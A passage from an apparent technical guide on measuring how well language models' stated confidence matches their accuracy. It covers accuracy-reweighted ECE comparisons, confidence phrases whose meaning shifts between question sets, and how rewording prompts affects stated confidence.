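The reweighting gives each right answer from the more accurate model a weight of $a_B/a_A$ and each wrong answer a weight of $(1-a_B)/(1-a_A)$, where $a_A$ is the higher accuracy and $a_B$ the lower. With accuracies of 80% and 60%, these weights are 0.75 and 2. After reweighting, both models in the example have an ECE of 0.26.

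These comparisons covered pairs of open models on five question sets. Some pairs were a small and a large model from one family, and others were the same model with more and less reasoning. Across the 40 combinations of pairs and question sets, the larger a model's lead in accuracy, the lower its ECE tended to be relative to the other model's (the correlation was −0.67). For verbalised confidence, reweighting reversed the ECE ranking in 53% of the comparisons between small and large models. The model with the lower ordinary ECE kept its lead under all three methods in only 27.5% of cases. Reversals were much less common when the two models' accuracies were within 10 points of each other.

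A reversal doesn't prove that the original ranking was wrong. Suppose one model always states 80% and is right 80% of the time, while another always states 65% and is right 60% of the time. Their ECEs are 0 and 0.05. Reweighting the first model's answers to an accuracy of 60% raises its ECE to 0.20, which reverses the ranking even though the model was perfectly calibrated. Reweighting has the same weakness as Matta and colleagues' group of wrong answers, because it changes the proportion of errors after the model has stated its confidence. A calibrated model that detected that the questions were harder would have stated lower confidence. Keeping only the questions on which both models had the same result also selects answers by whether they were correct. Having both models rate the same answers avoids this problem, but it measures how well they judge a pool in which half the answers came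 from another model.

Whether to control for accuracy depends on what the tester wants to know. A user choosing between two models for a certain kind of question is affected by each model's actual accuracy as well as its confidence. If one model's stated confidence is off by 8 points and the other's by 26, the first model's confidence is more reliable for that user, even if the only reason is that it answers more questions correctly. This user needs the ordinary ECE and a measure of discrimination rather than the reweighted score.

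Controlling for accuracy is more useful to a researcher who wants to know whether a larger model or more reasoning has improved confidence separately from accuracy. It can also show how calibration might worsen on harder questions. If the model with 80% accuracy gets only 60% of the harder questions right, and its confidence on right and wrong answers stays the same, its ECE will rise from 0.08 to 0.26. It is reasonable to assume that confidence will stay the same for a model whose confidence is nearly constant, but only a batch of the harder questions can test this.

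### Phrases that change their meaning

A tester can correct a model's confidence using marked answers, for example by measuring how often the model is right when it writes "fairly certain". In *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation*, Liu, Zong and colleagues (2025) tested whether such a correction carries over to other questions, using seven models and seven question sets on subjects including commonsense, mathematics, medicine and law. On one set, for instance, GPT-4o used "fairly certain" in 31 answers and got 20 of them right, so the researchers gave the phrase a value of 65%.

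They calculated these values on one part of each question set, then used them as confidences for new questions from the same set and for questions from the other sets. They also asked the models for numerical confidence. These are some of the ECEs:

| Model | Phrases, same set | Phrases, other sets | Stated numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.086 | 0.118 | 0.076 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.048 | 0.104 | 0.089 |
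| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.101 | 0.160 | 0.227 |
| Average of all seven | 0.082 | 0.177 | 0.166 |

The average ECE of the phrases more than doubled when the questions came from a different set. Comparing the phrases with stated numbers is less informative, because the researchers had fitted the phrases' values to marked answers but used the numbers as the models gave them. A similar correction to the numbers might have lowered their ECE on the same set, but it might also have failed on other sets.

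The phrases' ranking by accuracy also changed between question sets. A phrase with relatively high accuracy on one set often had relatively low accuracy on another, and the average rank correlation between sets was 0.21. Small samples account for some of this. The Wilson interval for 20 right out of 31 runs from 47% to 79%, and Liu and colleagues included phrases that appeared as few as ten times. But the average correlation was still 0.21 when they required at least 100 appearances, so small samples can't be the main reason.

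The accuracy of answers given with a particular confidence phrase mostly followed the model's overall accuracy on the question set, with an average correlation of 0.76. Answers marked "fairly certain" were thus more accurate on sets where the model did well overall, much as if the model had stated the same confidence while the base rate changed. A tester who has translated phrases into percentages on one kind of question should therefore repeat the translation for another kind.

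### Rewording the question and changing the answer

The wording of a prompt can also change while its subject stays the same. Xia and colleagues kept each question fixed and used ten versions of the instruction, such as "answer the question" and "provide an answer to the question". They compared confidence only between answers with the same meaning. Averaged over 11 models, the standard deviation of stated confidence across the versions was about 1 percentage point on SciQ, a set of science questions, and 2 points on PopQA.

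Another test makes this steadiness less impressive. Xia and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question and compared the model's confidence in its most common answer with its confidence in its rarest one. After they subtracted the differences that occurred between answers with the same meaning, the gap in verbalised confidence was 3 points on SciQ and 7 on PopQA. The gaps were 18 and 25 points when the same models judged an answer true or false and the researchers used the probability of "true" as the confidence. The answers therefore differed in ways the models could detect, but their stated confidence hardly changed. The test doesn't check whether the answers are correct, so a larger change is not necessarily in the right direction.

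Rewording the question itself can have a much larger effect. Matta and colleagues asked the same factual questions in different wordings and found that stated confidence had an average spread of 17 points for Gemma 3 27B and 64 points for Llama 3.3 70B, compared with 2.5 points for their Qwen reasoning model. Unlike Xia and colleagues, they did not require the answers to stay the same, so some of the spread may reflect changes in the answer. They also tested these models on only 35 facts.

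A tester can separate the two effects by writing a second version of the template for all 40 bridges and first counting how many answers change. If the answer for a bridge stays the same, any difference in confidence comes from the wording or from random variation between replies. If the answer changes, at most one of the two dates can be right, so a model that states 90% for both is overconfident on that pair.
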